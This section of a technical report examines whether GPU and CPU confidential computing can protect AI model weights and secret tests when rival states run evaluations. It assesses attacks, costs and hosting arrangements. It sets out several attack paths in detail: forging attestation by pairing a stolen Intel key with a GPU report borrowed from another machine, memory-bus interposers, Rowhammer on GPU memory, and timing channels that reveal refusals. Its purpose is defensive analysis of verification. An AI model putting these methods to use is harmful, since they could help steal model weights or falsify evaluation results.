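The host can copy everything that passes through the staging buffer, so the secrecy of the weights depends on the encryption keys. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) counted 44 keys on an H100, all derived from one shared secret. The driver keeps its copies of the keys inside the virtual machine, and a host that reads the right ones there can later decrypt the weights it recorded.

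### What NVIDIA encrypts in each generation

Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the GPU. Fast links called NVLink connect the GPUs to one another. Sources disagree about whether confidential mode encrypts the memory or the links. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the Hopper-generation H100 leaves both unprotected and that the later Blackwell-generation B100 encrypts both. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential software on clusters, describes encrypted GPU memory as a general feature of confidential mode.

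NVIDIA's own documents settle the question for the links, but only partly for the memory:

| | Hopper | Blackwell B200 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the processor | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected area |
| NVLink between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected area |
| Stacked memory | Unencrypted | No clear claim of encryption | "Protected", by unstated means |

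NVIDIA left Hopper's stacked memory unencrypted because an ordinary interposer cannot reach inside the package. For Blackwell, the best evidence is NVIDIA's release notes (2025), which state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, encrypts its traffic to those chips, but make no such statement about the B200. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in the B200's memory, but they list only the PCIe link, the command channel and NVLink as encrypted boundaries. An adviser should assume that the B200's stacked memory is unencrypted unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise.

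*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) implied that the H100 also encrypted NVLink traffic, but when NVIDIA released its eight-GPU mode for Hopper, it left out this encryption to improve performance. GPUs that share a model exchange intermediate results over NVLink, so a host that tapped these links might learn about the tests and answers, or alter them.

Two states whose model needs several GPUs should therefore choose Blackwell over Hopper. The necessary software is recent. According to NVIDIA's release notes, Blackwell was still limited to one GPU per confidential virtual machine in August 2025, while Asad and Grunseid used eight in June 2026.

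For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including the links between them, as one security domain. It states that GPU memory will be protected but doesn't specify whether the memory will be encrypted or whether access to it will only be blocked.

### Why the GPU depends on the processor's enclave

A GPU signs its attestation reports with a key that traces back to a secret in its fuses. This scheme is better in some ways than the processors' schemes. According to Nertney, NVIDIA destroys its copies of the private identity keys during manufacturing, whereas Intel keeps copies of its root keys. The GPU also mixes measurements of its firmware into the attestation key, a step that Shen and Qin discussed for AMD's processors.

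The GPU's attestation report shows only that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is in confidential mode with known firmware. It does not identify the program sending work to the GPU.

That program runs in the confidential virtual machine, which holds the weights before the GPU does, checks the GPU's report, keeps the session keys and has full control of the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine "effectively undermines the integrity" of the GPU's protection. A host that took over the virtual machine, for example with Mior or DDRop, could get the weights without attacking the GPU. It could make the GPU send them back and decrypt them with the driver's keys.

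### A GPU report borrowed from another computer

The TEE.fail attack on the processor also breaks GPU attestation because confidential virtual machines are "the trust anchor" for NVIDIA's mode, according to the researchers (quoted in SecurityWeek). They write on their website that stolen attestation keys let attackers run AI workloads "without any TEE protections" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

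In an evaluation, the attack would go as follows:

1. The host runs its own software on an ordinary virtual machine and a GPU with confidential mode off.
2. It uses a stolen Intel key to sign a processor report with the agreed measurement.
3. It forwards the verifier's random number to a genuine GPU in confidential mode on another computer, and that GPU signs a valid report.
4. It presents the two reports together.

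Each report passes its own check. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that the deception works because NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. Both states would release their keys, and the host could read the weights and tests directly.

To tie the GPU's report to the processor's, both would have to include a hash of the key for the encrypted session between the GPU and the virtual machine. The processor's report would also have to include the GPU's identity. A borrowed report would then show a session with the wrong computer.

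Intel and AMD are developing a more thorough connection called trusted I/O. A trusted component on the processor's side, such as the TDX module, checks the GPU's identity and firmware and passes the evidence to the virtual machine. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the hardware lets it use private memory over an encrypted link, without a staging buffer. The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support this. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained its first support in February 2026, while NVIDIA's driver then still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell.

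Binding the reports together would stop a host from borrowing a GPU report, but it would not stop a host that has stolen the processor's key. With that key, the host could connect a genuine GPU to its own software and forge a matching processor report. The GPU would be in confidential mode, but the host's software would hold the session keys.

The two states can also register each GPU and reject reports from any other. The host would then need a registered GPU to sign the report, but it could still run the model on a different one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's attestation does not show where a machine is. Inspectors therefore have to make sure that the guarded machine contains the registered GPUs and no others.

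### What the host can see on the way to the GPU

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined whether a host could learn anything from the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. They used an AMD server with SEV-SNP and H100 GPUs, assigned one GPU to the virtual machine and turned on confidential mode. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls to the encryption library and used the hypervisor to read the shared memory. They used NVIDIA's patents to help interpret the results.

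Researchers first checked the GPU's firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte area through which a host normally controls the GPU. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of these fields do.

They then identified six paths for data:

| Path | Protected | Exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents of commands and replies | Headers, queue positions |
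| Small memory transfers | Contents | Rough size, through timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents | The moment a fault occurs |
| Memory shared by processor and GPU | Working commands and data | Queue and completion signals of the set-up channel |
| Erasing of GPU memory | Commands against alteration | The commands themselves, completion signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs | Unknown | Unknown |

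The first path has the most significant flaw. Each command has an unencrypted header, and unencrypted pointers show which command comes next. The table that lists their locations begins with its own address, so the host can easily find it by scanning memory for a page whose first entry is that page's address. The host can then follow the GPU's activity and sometimes infer the type of command. It may also change the pointers so that the GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands, although it cannot forge the commands' contents.

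The timing signal on the second path is weak. Among 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, but the timings for the smaller sizes looked alike.

None of these leaks exposed weights or prompts. But weights, prompts and the model's program travel over the CUDA path, which the researchers could not check because its software is closed. They could see which keys the software requested, but they had to infer how it used them. They also could not inspect the firmware inside the GPU. NVIDIA's patents and a talk by its staff name different components as responsible for attestation.

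Asad and Grunseid recorded decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes while a B200 returned 8.25 gibibytes of data, so the software on the CUDA path seems to encrypt large transfers. This does not show that it also encrypts every small item, such as the settings for each calculation. Two states with enough bargaining power could ask NVIDIA to let their experts inspect the closed code.

### Interconnects, power and timing

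Researchers have found several indirect signals from GPUs. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) measured traffic on NVLink using NVIDIA's built-in performance counters and the delays that occurred when two programs shared a link. They tested two types of GPU that have no confidential mode, the Tesla P100 in their own server and the V100 in Google's cloud.

The attack identified which of 18 applications, including deep-learning models, was running, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 97.8%. It also recognised which of 50 characters a graphics program was drawing, with a score of 91.6%, or just over 88% when run from a separate virtual machine. It did not recover weights or prompts.

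Confidential mode disables the performance counters. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, one virtual machine also gets all eight GPUs, so no other virtual machine can compete for the links. A host with a probe might still measure how busy the links are, because encryption hides the content of the traffic but not its amount.

Power use can reveal a model's architecture. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded power and temperature about seven times per second on a GTX 1660 Ti laptop GPU and an A40 data-centre GPU, both without confidential mode. Models with more layers used more power in a recognisable pattern. From two-minute recordings, a classifier identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy and an image model's with 91%. It could also determine the number of layers and attention heads, the parallel units that relate words to one another. The classifier did not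 recover weights or prompts.

The classifier was trained on recordings of known models, so it would be less reliable on a secret model with a new design. NVIDIA replied that operators should disable such readings for confidential computing. Disabling them keeps other customers from seeing the readings, but a host can attach its own meter to the power cable, and an inexpensive meter can easily take seven readings per second.

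A third signal passes through the server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a program on one GPU that timed its own reads from main memory. Those reads slowed down when a model on another GPU wrote to main memory. The tests used RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO Blackwell cards without confidential mode.

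The length of each slowdown showed how long the model spent writing its answer. When the program could separate one answer from the next, its estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of up to 0.99 with the true lengths. It could separate them in six of nine runs with the larger models. It could sometimes also tell whether a model had refused a question, because refusals were shorter. Its balanced accuracy was 95.5% for one small model, where guessing would give 50%. It could not tell for Mistral-7B, which rarely refused.

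| Study | Confidential mode | Revealed | Weights or prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NVBleed* | Not available | Application, image being drawn | No |
| *Energon* | Not available | Model family, layers, attention heads | No |
| Song and colleagues | Off | Answer length, some refusals | No |

If a safety evaluation asks the model for dangerous help, the number of refusals may be almost the same as the score. A host that could count refusals during the evaluation could abort it before a bad result came out.

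The published attack might not work in confidential mode, because it needed a model that kept part of its data in main memory and wrote to it continuously, and transfers through staging buffers gave no signal. But Song and colleagues assumed the attacker was a neighbouring customer without special privileges. A host can watch the staging buffers and command queues directly, which may show more clearly when each answer begins and ends.

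The agreed software can hide this signal by answering many questions at once. In the experiment, the program could not separate two answers that overlapped. The software could also make the model generate the same number of words for every question and discard the excess.

### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. If a program reads one row of cells rapidly, the neighbouring rows can lose charge and some of their bits may flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write.

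Researchers at the University of Toronto brought the attack to NVIDIA GPUs in 2025 with GPUHammer. On an RTX A6000 workstation card, one flipped bit in a model's weights cut its accuracy at recognising images from about 80% to under 1%. A single bit can do this because of how computers store numbers. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent can multiply a weight by $2^{16}$, so that

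$$0.01 \times 2^{16} \approx 655$$

One such weight can drown out the others in its layer.

In 2026 other teams went further. Schneier (2026) reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that an attack called GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000. GeForge used the flips to alter the GPU's page tables, which let it read and write all of the GPU's memory and then the computer's main memory. GDDRHammer gained much the same access by a slightly different method. Both attacks required the computer's IOMMU, which restricts the main memory a device can reach, to be off, as it is by default. A third attack worked on an RTX A6000 even with the IOMMU on.

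All these attacks worked on GDDR graphics memory, which workstation and gaming cards carry as separate chips. The Toronto team also tested an A100, an older data-centre GPU with stacked memory, and found no bit flips. That is encouraging, but one result on one generation does not show that the stacked memory in Hopper or Blackwell is immune.

The attacker must run a program on the victim's GPU, so a dedicated evaluation has a better defence. If one confidential virtual machine has sole use of the GPU and runs only the agreed software, the host has nowhere to run such a program. A host that took over the virtual machine could run one, but it could then change the answers more easily in other ways.

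Checking for flipped bits is still worthwhile because it also catches accidental errors. The software verifies the hash of the weights before loading them, so it would miss a later change in GPU memory. To detect such a change, it could copy the weights back at the end of the run and hash them again. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured, copying a trillion one-byte weights from eight GPUs would take about 12 seconds, plus hashing time. Error-correcting memory, which NVIDIA recommended after GPUHammer, repairs most single flipped bits and should also be on.

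### Reaching the memory itself

The two kinds of memory also differ in how exposed they are to physical attacks. On a workstation card, the wires between the GPU and its memory chips run across the circuit board, where an attacker could attach probes. This is presumably why NVIDIA encrypts that traffic on the RTX PRO 6000. NVIDIA doesn't encrypt the traffic between the GPU and its memory inside a Hopper package, so only the packaging keeps a host from reading the weights there.

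Gu and colleagues think that opening a package to probe the stacked memory would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. Damage would be a bigger obstacle to reading the weights than to extracting an attestation key, because the weights are in GPU memory only during the run and are lost without power. The host would have to open the package beforehand without damaging it, then read the memory while the GPU was working. Resetting the GPU to read leftover data wouldn't help, because the GPU blocks access to its memory after a reset until its firmware has erased it.

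A laboratory could instead destroy a GPU to read the identity key in its fuses, and then forge that GPU's reports indefinitely. But a host doesn't need this attack as long as verifiers accept a report from any genuine GPU, because it can borrow one.

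## Estimating what a break would cost a state and how long it would take

News reports on enclave attacks tend to quote a price of a few hundred dollars or a time of a few minutes. These figures say little about what a state would have to spend, because they mix up four different quantities:

- **Research effort** is the work of finding a weakness and turning it into a reliable attack.
- **Parts** are the equipment for one copy of the finished attack.
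- **Time with the machine** is how long someone needs physical access to the server.
- **Time to extract** is how long the attack runs before it yields the key or the data.

Accounts of TEE.fail give the price of parts and the time the attack takes, but not the research effort behind it. Chuang and colleagues put the parts at under $1,000. Extracting Intel's certification key took about 15 minutes, so the three minutes in Schneier's account probably refer to fitting the device. Before the six researchers could record anything useful, they had to work out how a fifth-generation Xeon distributes addresses over its memory modules, which Intel's customers normally don't need to know.

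### What a $159 parts list leaves out

The parts for DDRop cost $75 for the interposer, $44 for a controller board and $40 for an off-the-shelf microcontroller. These figures exclude the labor of De Meulemeester and colleagues, a team of nine at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, some of whom had already built the interposer for Battering RAM.

The researchers have not published their working hours. If each of the nine spent between a tenth of a year and half a year on the project, the total was 0.9 to 4.5 person-years. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that is $180,000 to $900,000, or roughly 1,100 to 5,700 times the $159 price of the parts. The parts price is a fair guide to the cost only for someone who copies the published design and uses it on the same kind of server.

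Google's two reviews of TDX give a better idea of the effort a software attack takes. Google Project Zero (2023), the company's vulnerability research team, reviewed the first version with Google Cloud before its release and confirmed ten vulnerabilities. The review took nine months, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*.

The second review covered version 1.5 and took five months in 2025. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. The worst flaw "would have allowed an untrusted operator to completely compromise the security guarantees of TDX", according to a statement quoted in CRN's trade-press article *Intel*. Intel has since fixed it.

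*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* has five authors. Even if all five worked on nothing else, finding that flaw took at most about two person-years. A state would not have had the guidance that Intel's engineers gave the reviewers, but it could have read the same public code.

### The main attacks compared

The table lists the equipment cost and the access each attack needs beyond ordinary control of the server's software.

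| Attack | Equipment | Further access | Chips attacked | What the attacker obtained | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ÆPIC Leak, 2022 | None | None | Some Intel processors with SGX | SGX attestation keys | Yes |
| TDXRay, 2026 | None | None | Intel Xeon with TDX | Prompts to a language model | None named, only coding guidance |
| Mior, 2026 | A graphics card | Boot firmware | AMD Zen 5 | Access to memory, forged measurement | Due December 2026 |
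| Root-seed extraction, 2026 | None | None | AMD Zen 3 (Milan) | Root seed behind attestation keys | No |
| VoltPillager, 2020 | About $30 | Two wires on the circuit board | Intel Core | RSA and AES keys | No |
| Voltage glitch, 2021 | About $42 | Wires on the circuit board | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Attestation secrets | No |
| Membuster, 2020 | $170,000, or from $6,500 a month | Memory socket | Intel with original SGX | Data from two programs | No |
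| WireTap, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Memory socket | Third-generation Xeon | SGX attestation key | No |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Memory socket | Fifth-generation Xeon, AMD Zen 5 | Intel certification key, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | No |
| BadRAM, 2024 | About $10 | Memory module, once | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generation | False attestation | Yes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | About $50 | Memory socket | Third-generation Xeon, AMD with DDR4 | Enclave data on Intel, false attestation on AMD | No |
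| DDRop, 2026 | $159 | Memory socket, boot firmware | Intel and AMD with DDR5 | Debug access and forged measurement on TDX | Partial, through cryptographic integrity mode |

The price of the equipment does not predict how much the attacker gains. Membuster, the most expensive attack, yielded the least. Vendors have fully patched only two of the twelve attacks, ÆPIC Leak and BadRAM, and a fix for Mior is due. No patch stops an interposer that reads the memory bus, so a state that invests in one can expect to use it for the life of the server.

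Intel points out that WireTap and Battering RAM both assume an attacker with direct access to the hardware. That access would be expensive for a foreign intelligence service, which would have to get an agent into a guarded building, but a hosting state has it at no cost unless the other state has guards at the machine.

### RAND's top category of attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them. RAND (2024) introduced the scale for the theft of model weights, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions. The two highest are:

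| | OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | OC5, top-priority operations |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 100 | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of published work |
| Duration | A year | Years |
| Budget for the one operation | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 billion |
| Frequency | More than 100 a year for each of the top states | A handful |

The classes describe operations rather than states, so one state can run operations of both classes. The figures are upper limits. A state could spend $1 billion to steal a model if it considered the target important enough, but the theft would not necessarily cost that much.

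A rival's best model could well be that important. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. O'Gara and colleagues put each leading developer's spending at hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

RAND's classes fit a hosting state imperfectly because most of RAND's analysis concerns a foreign state trying to get in secretly. RAND warns that organisations will have a much harder time if their own country's intelligence services are willing to act against them at home. A developer state that sends its encrypted weights to a rival's territory is in a similar position.

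### An estimate for a new, fully patched server

Suppose the host wants to get the key to the weights or be able to forge an attestation report. The server is from a recent generation and has every available patch, and the agreed software is carefully written. The host could adapt a published memory-bus attack, look for a new flaw in the processor or its firmware, or extract secrets from the silicon in a laboratory.

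The cost is roughly

$$\text{cost} = \text{people} \times \frac{\text{months}}{12} \times \text{cost per person-year} + \text{replica servers} + \text{laboratory}$$

The estimate below assumes $300,000 per person-year, $30,000 for a server without GPUs and $500,000 for a complete server with eight GPUs.

| | Adapt a bus attack | Find a new flaw | Extract secrets from silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 6 | 20 | 60 |
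| Months | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Staff | $0.9 million | $6 million | $36 million |
| Servers without GPUs | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Complete servers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Laboratory | $0.2 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| **Estimated total** | **$1.7 million** | **$9.2 million** | **$59 million** |

These totals are estimates, and no state has published figures that could confirm them. Published research partly supports the two cheaper columns. TEE.fail had six authors, and De Meulemeester's successive teams published Battering RAM nine months after BadRAM and DDRop a year after that. The estimate for finding a new flaw assumes four times as many people as Google's second TDX review and more than twice the time. The silicon column is the least certain because no one has publicly extracted an attestation secret this way from a modern server processor.

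The search for a new flaw fits within the budget of a standard operation, and the leading states can run more than a hundred such operations a year. The silicon approach would exceed that budget but use only about 6% of the limit for a top-priority operation. It would cost less than the reported cost of training GPT-4.

### Which assumptions matter most

The estimate depends most on whether the new server still encrypts memory deterministically. If it does, the observation method behind TEE.fail should still work, and the host mainly has to build an interposer for the new memory and learn the new address layout. If the server changes the ciphertext at every write and detects old data, the host can't use the cheapest approach, and the estimate starts at about $9 million.

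The state's earlier work affects the estimate almost as much. RAND notes that analysts often price an attack from start to finish, although a state that already has the tools pays much less for each further use. If the host already has an unpublished flaw that works on the server, five people might need two months to test it, at a cost of about $750,000 including one complete server.

A team may also find nothing. If a team of 20 has a 40% chance of success within a year, three independent teams have a combined chance of

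$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^3 \approx 78\%$$

The cost rises to about $28 million, which a state could afford for a priority target. But the three teams would have to try different ideas, because if they all tried the same one and it didn't work, all three would fail.

Staff costs make up about two thirds of the $9.2 million. Halving the cost per person-year lowers the total to $6.2 million, while doubling the number of replica servers raises it only to $10.4 million. The total therefore depends much less on the price of a server than on the size of the team or the length of the search.

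The months in the table run from the day the host can buy the same kind of server, which may be long before the two states agree on an evaluation. If the server has been on sale for 18 months, a host that started early could already have finished a one-year search. With a newer server, the host has had less time to prepare, but honest researchers have also had less time to find and report flaws.

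Experts disagree about how capable the strongest attackers are. The 32 specialists RAND interviewed for its study agreed much more about ordinary criminals than about leading states, and their answers varied especially widely on side-channel attacks. The estimate is therefore best treated as accurate to within a factor of several, so the difference between, say, $9 million and $20 million is too small to rely on.

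### What a state has that academics lack

A state can rehearse on machines identical to the target. The Mior team lacked the equipment to test more than one AMD generation, but a state can buy that equipment, or the exact board, processor and memory modules that the two sides have agreed on. It can also keep practising after the attack first works. If an attack succeeds 300 times in a row, its failure rate is probably below 1%. At 15 minutes per attempt, 300 attempts would take about 25 hours on three replicas.

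States also keep secret the flaws they find, whereas academic teams report theirs to the vendor and publish them, which starts work on a patch. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said the public never learned of the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about. The published record therefore shows only the minimum that states can do. An unpublished flaw can still become useless if someone else reports it. If a host knows of two unrelated flaws, and each has a 30% chance of being patched before the evaluation, it has a 91% chance of still having at least one it can use.

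A third advantage is that a state can put pressure on suppliers. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe how someone could plant an interposer or swap a memory module while a server is in transit. A state can order a carrier, a board maker or a data-centre company to cooperate, and forbid it to tell anyone. Cooperation from the processor's vendor would help even more, because the state would then not need to break the chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so the United States is in the best position to apply this pressure, and its rivals have reason to worry even about servers on their own territory.

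Finally, a state that hosts the hardware has legal power over the site. It can exclude inspectors from a building, close a road or declare an emergency, while a university team that installed an attack device in someone else's data centre would be committing a crime. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled physical access among the ways to install their device, and KU Leuven mentions large-scale government surveillance as a way to carry out Battering RAM.

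Researchers on AI agreements have reached similar conclusions about commercial hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider enclaves for testing a rival's model and warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities to resist the most advanced states, with strictly separated systems, one-way data links, and components with important properties that have been mathematically proved. An ordinary server with confidential computing enabled has few of these protections.

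### How AI changes the cost

Researchers already use AI to look for flaws in enclaves. According to Intel, Google's second review of TDX combined manual code review with Google's own bug-finding tools and off-the-shelf AI such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model is now far behind the best ones.

Better AI models should lower the cost of software attacks in particular. Finding a flaw in an enclave's firmware mostly means reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it might fail and writing a program to check. A computer can test each guess quickly and detect success, such as a program reading memory it should not be able to read. A state that has a capable model without effective safeguards can also run thousands of copies of it at once.

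Physical attacks depend more on work that AI cannot yet speed up as much. A factory has to make each circuit board, a technician has to solder it, and a glitch experiment can run only as fast as the machine restarts. Mistakes can destroy the processor. AI can help design the board and interpret the recordings, but running more copies of a model does not speed up an oscilloscope's measurements.

A simple calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose each programme takes 12 months and AI makes analysis and programming five times faster, while laboratory work and rehearsal take as long as before:

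| | Analysis and programming | Laboratory work and rehearsal | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software attack | 9 months | 3 months | $9/5 + 3 = 4.8$ months |
| Physical attack | 3 months | 9 months | $3/5 + 9 = 9.6$ months |

The software programme becomes 60% shorter and the physical one only 20% shorter. Nobody has measured the factor of five or the division of the work, but the software programme is shortened more whenever analysis and programming make up a larger share of its work than of the physical programme's.

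AI also helps defenders. Intel fixed the flaws that Google's AI-assisted second review found. That review took four months less than the first, but AI may not be the reason, because the two covered different code and only the second had a live machine for tests. Vendors that search their own code with the best models before a processor goes on sale may leave fewer flaws for a state to find. But they cannot change the memory encryption in processors they have already sold, so physical attacks could become relatively more attractive as the software becomes more secure.

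### Reasons the cost could be higher

All the published attacks took place in laboratories, where the researchers chose the machine and often the program they attacked, and could restart after a crash. Some also had help that a host would not have, such as the altered victim kernel in the Skyfall test. Turning such a demonstration into a tool that works against someone else's measured software may take longer than the original research.

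The tool also has to work on the first attempt. If an operation has five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the operation succeeds only about 77% of the time. To raise that to 95%, each step must succeed about 99% of the time. A university team can publish an attack that works 77% of the time, but a state might consider a nearly one-in-four chance of exposure unacceptable.

Secrecy adds further costs. The host has to buy replicas without revealing why, limit the number of people who know the plan, and remove every trace before an inspection. If secrecy and reliability together tripled the staff cost, the estimate for finding a new flaw would rise from $9.2 million to about $21 million. Under the same assumption, the silicon approach would cost about $131 million, which is 13% of RAND's limit for a top-priority operation.

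A short evaluation limits some attacks more than others. If a run lasts under two hours, as in the trial by the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic, a host that has to read data from the running enclave must succeed within that time, so an attack that needs days of recordings would fail. But a host that wants the attestation key can extract it weeks earlier, when the machine is empty and no one from the other state is watching.

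## Choosing where the hardware stands and who holds it

Most of the attacks that no patch can stop require someone to open the server or handle it before the evaluation begins. Two states can decide who gets that access, even though they cannot make today's processors resist these attacks. The table compares six ways to decide who gets access.

| Arrangement | Who could attack | What they could gain | What the states must still trust |
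|---|---|---|---|
| The developer state hosts | Developer state | The tests, a false pass | The enclave |
| The evaluator state hosts | Evaluator state | The weights, a false fail | The enclave |
| A commercial cloud hosts | The company, its staff, its home state | Weights, tests, a false result | The enclave and the company |
| A neutral country hosts | That country, or a state that pressures or infiltrates it | Weights, tests, a false result | The enclave and the country |
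| Both states share custody of one site | Either state, if it gets past the other's guards | The other's secret, a false result | The guards, and the processor if they share one |
| Each state runs its own machine beside the other's | Either state, through its own machine or the walls of the room | The other's secret | Its own processor, the parts that connect the machines, and the room |

In the first four arrangements, both states also depend on the processor's vendor.

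### Hosting by one of the two states

Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, why a state may trust hardware on its own territory far more than hardware elsewhere. The host decides which equipment and people may enter and can monitor any signals that come out, so it has good reason to believe that nobody is stealing its data. The other state has the same worries about hardware on the host's territory.

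One state may have much more to lose from a leak than the other. Harack and colleagues give the example of a highly sensitive military model that has to comply with fairly generic rules. The evaluator state would lose little if the tests for those rules leaked, so the developer state has the better claim to host the hardware. Its claim is weaker if the tests are also costly and sensitive.

The developer state has another reason to keep the weights at home, however good the enclave is. If it sends them abroad, even encrypted, the host can keep the file and wait for the key to leak. Cankaya, in a 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, therefore sees an advantage in evaluating the model inside the owner's facilities, so that not even encrypted data leaves. But an owner with many facilities needs many secure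 rooms, and secrets could leak from each one.

Medical researchers have used both approaches. According to *Double Blind Evals*, the MedPerf platform tests medical AI on private data that never leaves the institution holding it. More recently, MedPerf's researchers evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in an enclave service on Google's cloud.

If the developer state hosts the hardware alone, the evaluator state has little protection against a false score, because a host with a stolen attestation key can sign any result. Unless the evaluator state can guard the machine, it should trust a good score little more than the developer state's own word.

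### Hiring a commercial cloud

After the TEE.fail attack, Imamura argued that a third party with no reason to attack either side should host this kind of work, and named cloud companies as natural candidates if they meet that condition. Their data centres are tightly controlled and often in undisclosed places, which makes it hard for an interested party to reach the machine.

The main objection is that a cloud company is subject to its home state's laws. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and the American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that American providers store abroad. A company from a third country would be better, but it might still depend on one of the rivals for its chips or much of its business. Keeping the location secret from both states also prevents them from posting guards at the machine.

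A commercial cloud is reasonable for a pilot such as Google's, where the developer was a company and the model was already on sale, but it is a poor choice for a model that a state would spend millions of dollars to steal.

### A neutral data centre that both states control

Harack and colleagues propose what they call a neutral mutually verified data centre for two rival states. A third state or an international institution would run it, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either rival. Both rivals would inspect and monitor the hardware and share physical control of the site. In normal operation, nothing would go in or out unless both agreed.

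For an evaluation at the neutral site, the developer state's data centre first produces a cryptographic commitment to the model, a short string, such as a hash, that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer state then sends the encrypted weights to the site, and the evaluator state sends its secret tests. Computers at the site check the weights against the commitment, run the tests and release only the result.

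Commitments can also show whether the tested model is the one the developer state uses. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, so that the states can later check that traffic against the developer state's claims.

If the automatic tests give an unclear answer, a human assessor could examine the model inside the site and report a single bit, pass or fail. Harack and colleagues suggest that the assessor might signal the result with just a flag visible from outside the fence. But nobody can erase the assessor's memory, so the strictest version would require the assessor to live in isolation for years afterwards, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

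The host country could also seize the site. Harack and colleagues accept this risk and compare the site to an embassy, which its own state guards but the surrounding country can still take by force. They would let each rival erase or even destroy every device that can hold data, without asking the other. The software should keep readable weights only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so that they can be erased quickly.

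A wipe that the other state can verify takes longer. In the method Cankaya describes, the states fill the machines with random data and then ask for random samples of it, which shows that no room is left for anything else. This takes tens of minutes for the main and GPU memory of a group of servers, and hours for their solid-state drives.

A developer state that has the right to erase the machines could wipe them when it expects a bad score, then claim that it had detected an intruder. The two states should therefore treat an unexplained wipe like any other unexplained abort and count it against whoever ordered it.

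A rival could also bribe or threaten the host country. Harack and colleagues recommend several neutral sites in different countries, so that no host can win concessions by threatening to close one. Having several sites doesn't stop a host from secretly letting in a technician, because that host would want its site to stay open. Only the guards from the two rival states can prevent that. The developer state should also send its weights to just one site at a time, since every extra copy is another target.

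Moving the weights abroad remains a risk even with joint guards. The developer state can reduce this risk by having its own staff carry the encrypted weights on a drive and keep the drive with them, so the file never crosses the host country's networks. But this protection ends if the host country seizes the site.

Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately. They also acknowledge that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that these problems are harder at a site that two rivals must both verify. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

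### One state holds the machine and the other holds the doors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for two states to share custody without a processor that both trust. In this "trusted cluster", the evaluator state supplies, guards and operates the chips. The developer state controls an outer room and decides what may leave. It can shield the room against radio signals, watch what appears on the operators' screens and search everyone on the way out.

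This arrangement does not need an enclave. The evaluator state can rely on the score because the chips are its own, and the developer state relies on the walls and searches to keep its weights secret.

The people are the weak point. A determined operator could memorise a 256-bit key, which is 64 hexadecimal characters, though not a trillion weights, so the software should never display a key. A guard might also take a bribe, but Baker and colleagues point out that a developer already accepts this risk in its own data centres.

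The evaluator state's chips may also be a different make from those the model was written for. The developer state would then have to convert its code. The alternative, simulating the original chips in software, takes around 10,000 times as much computation, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed.

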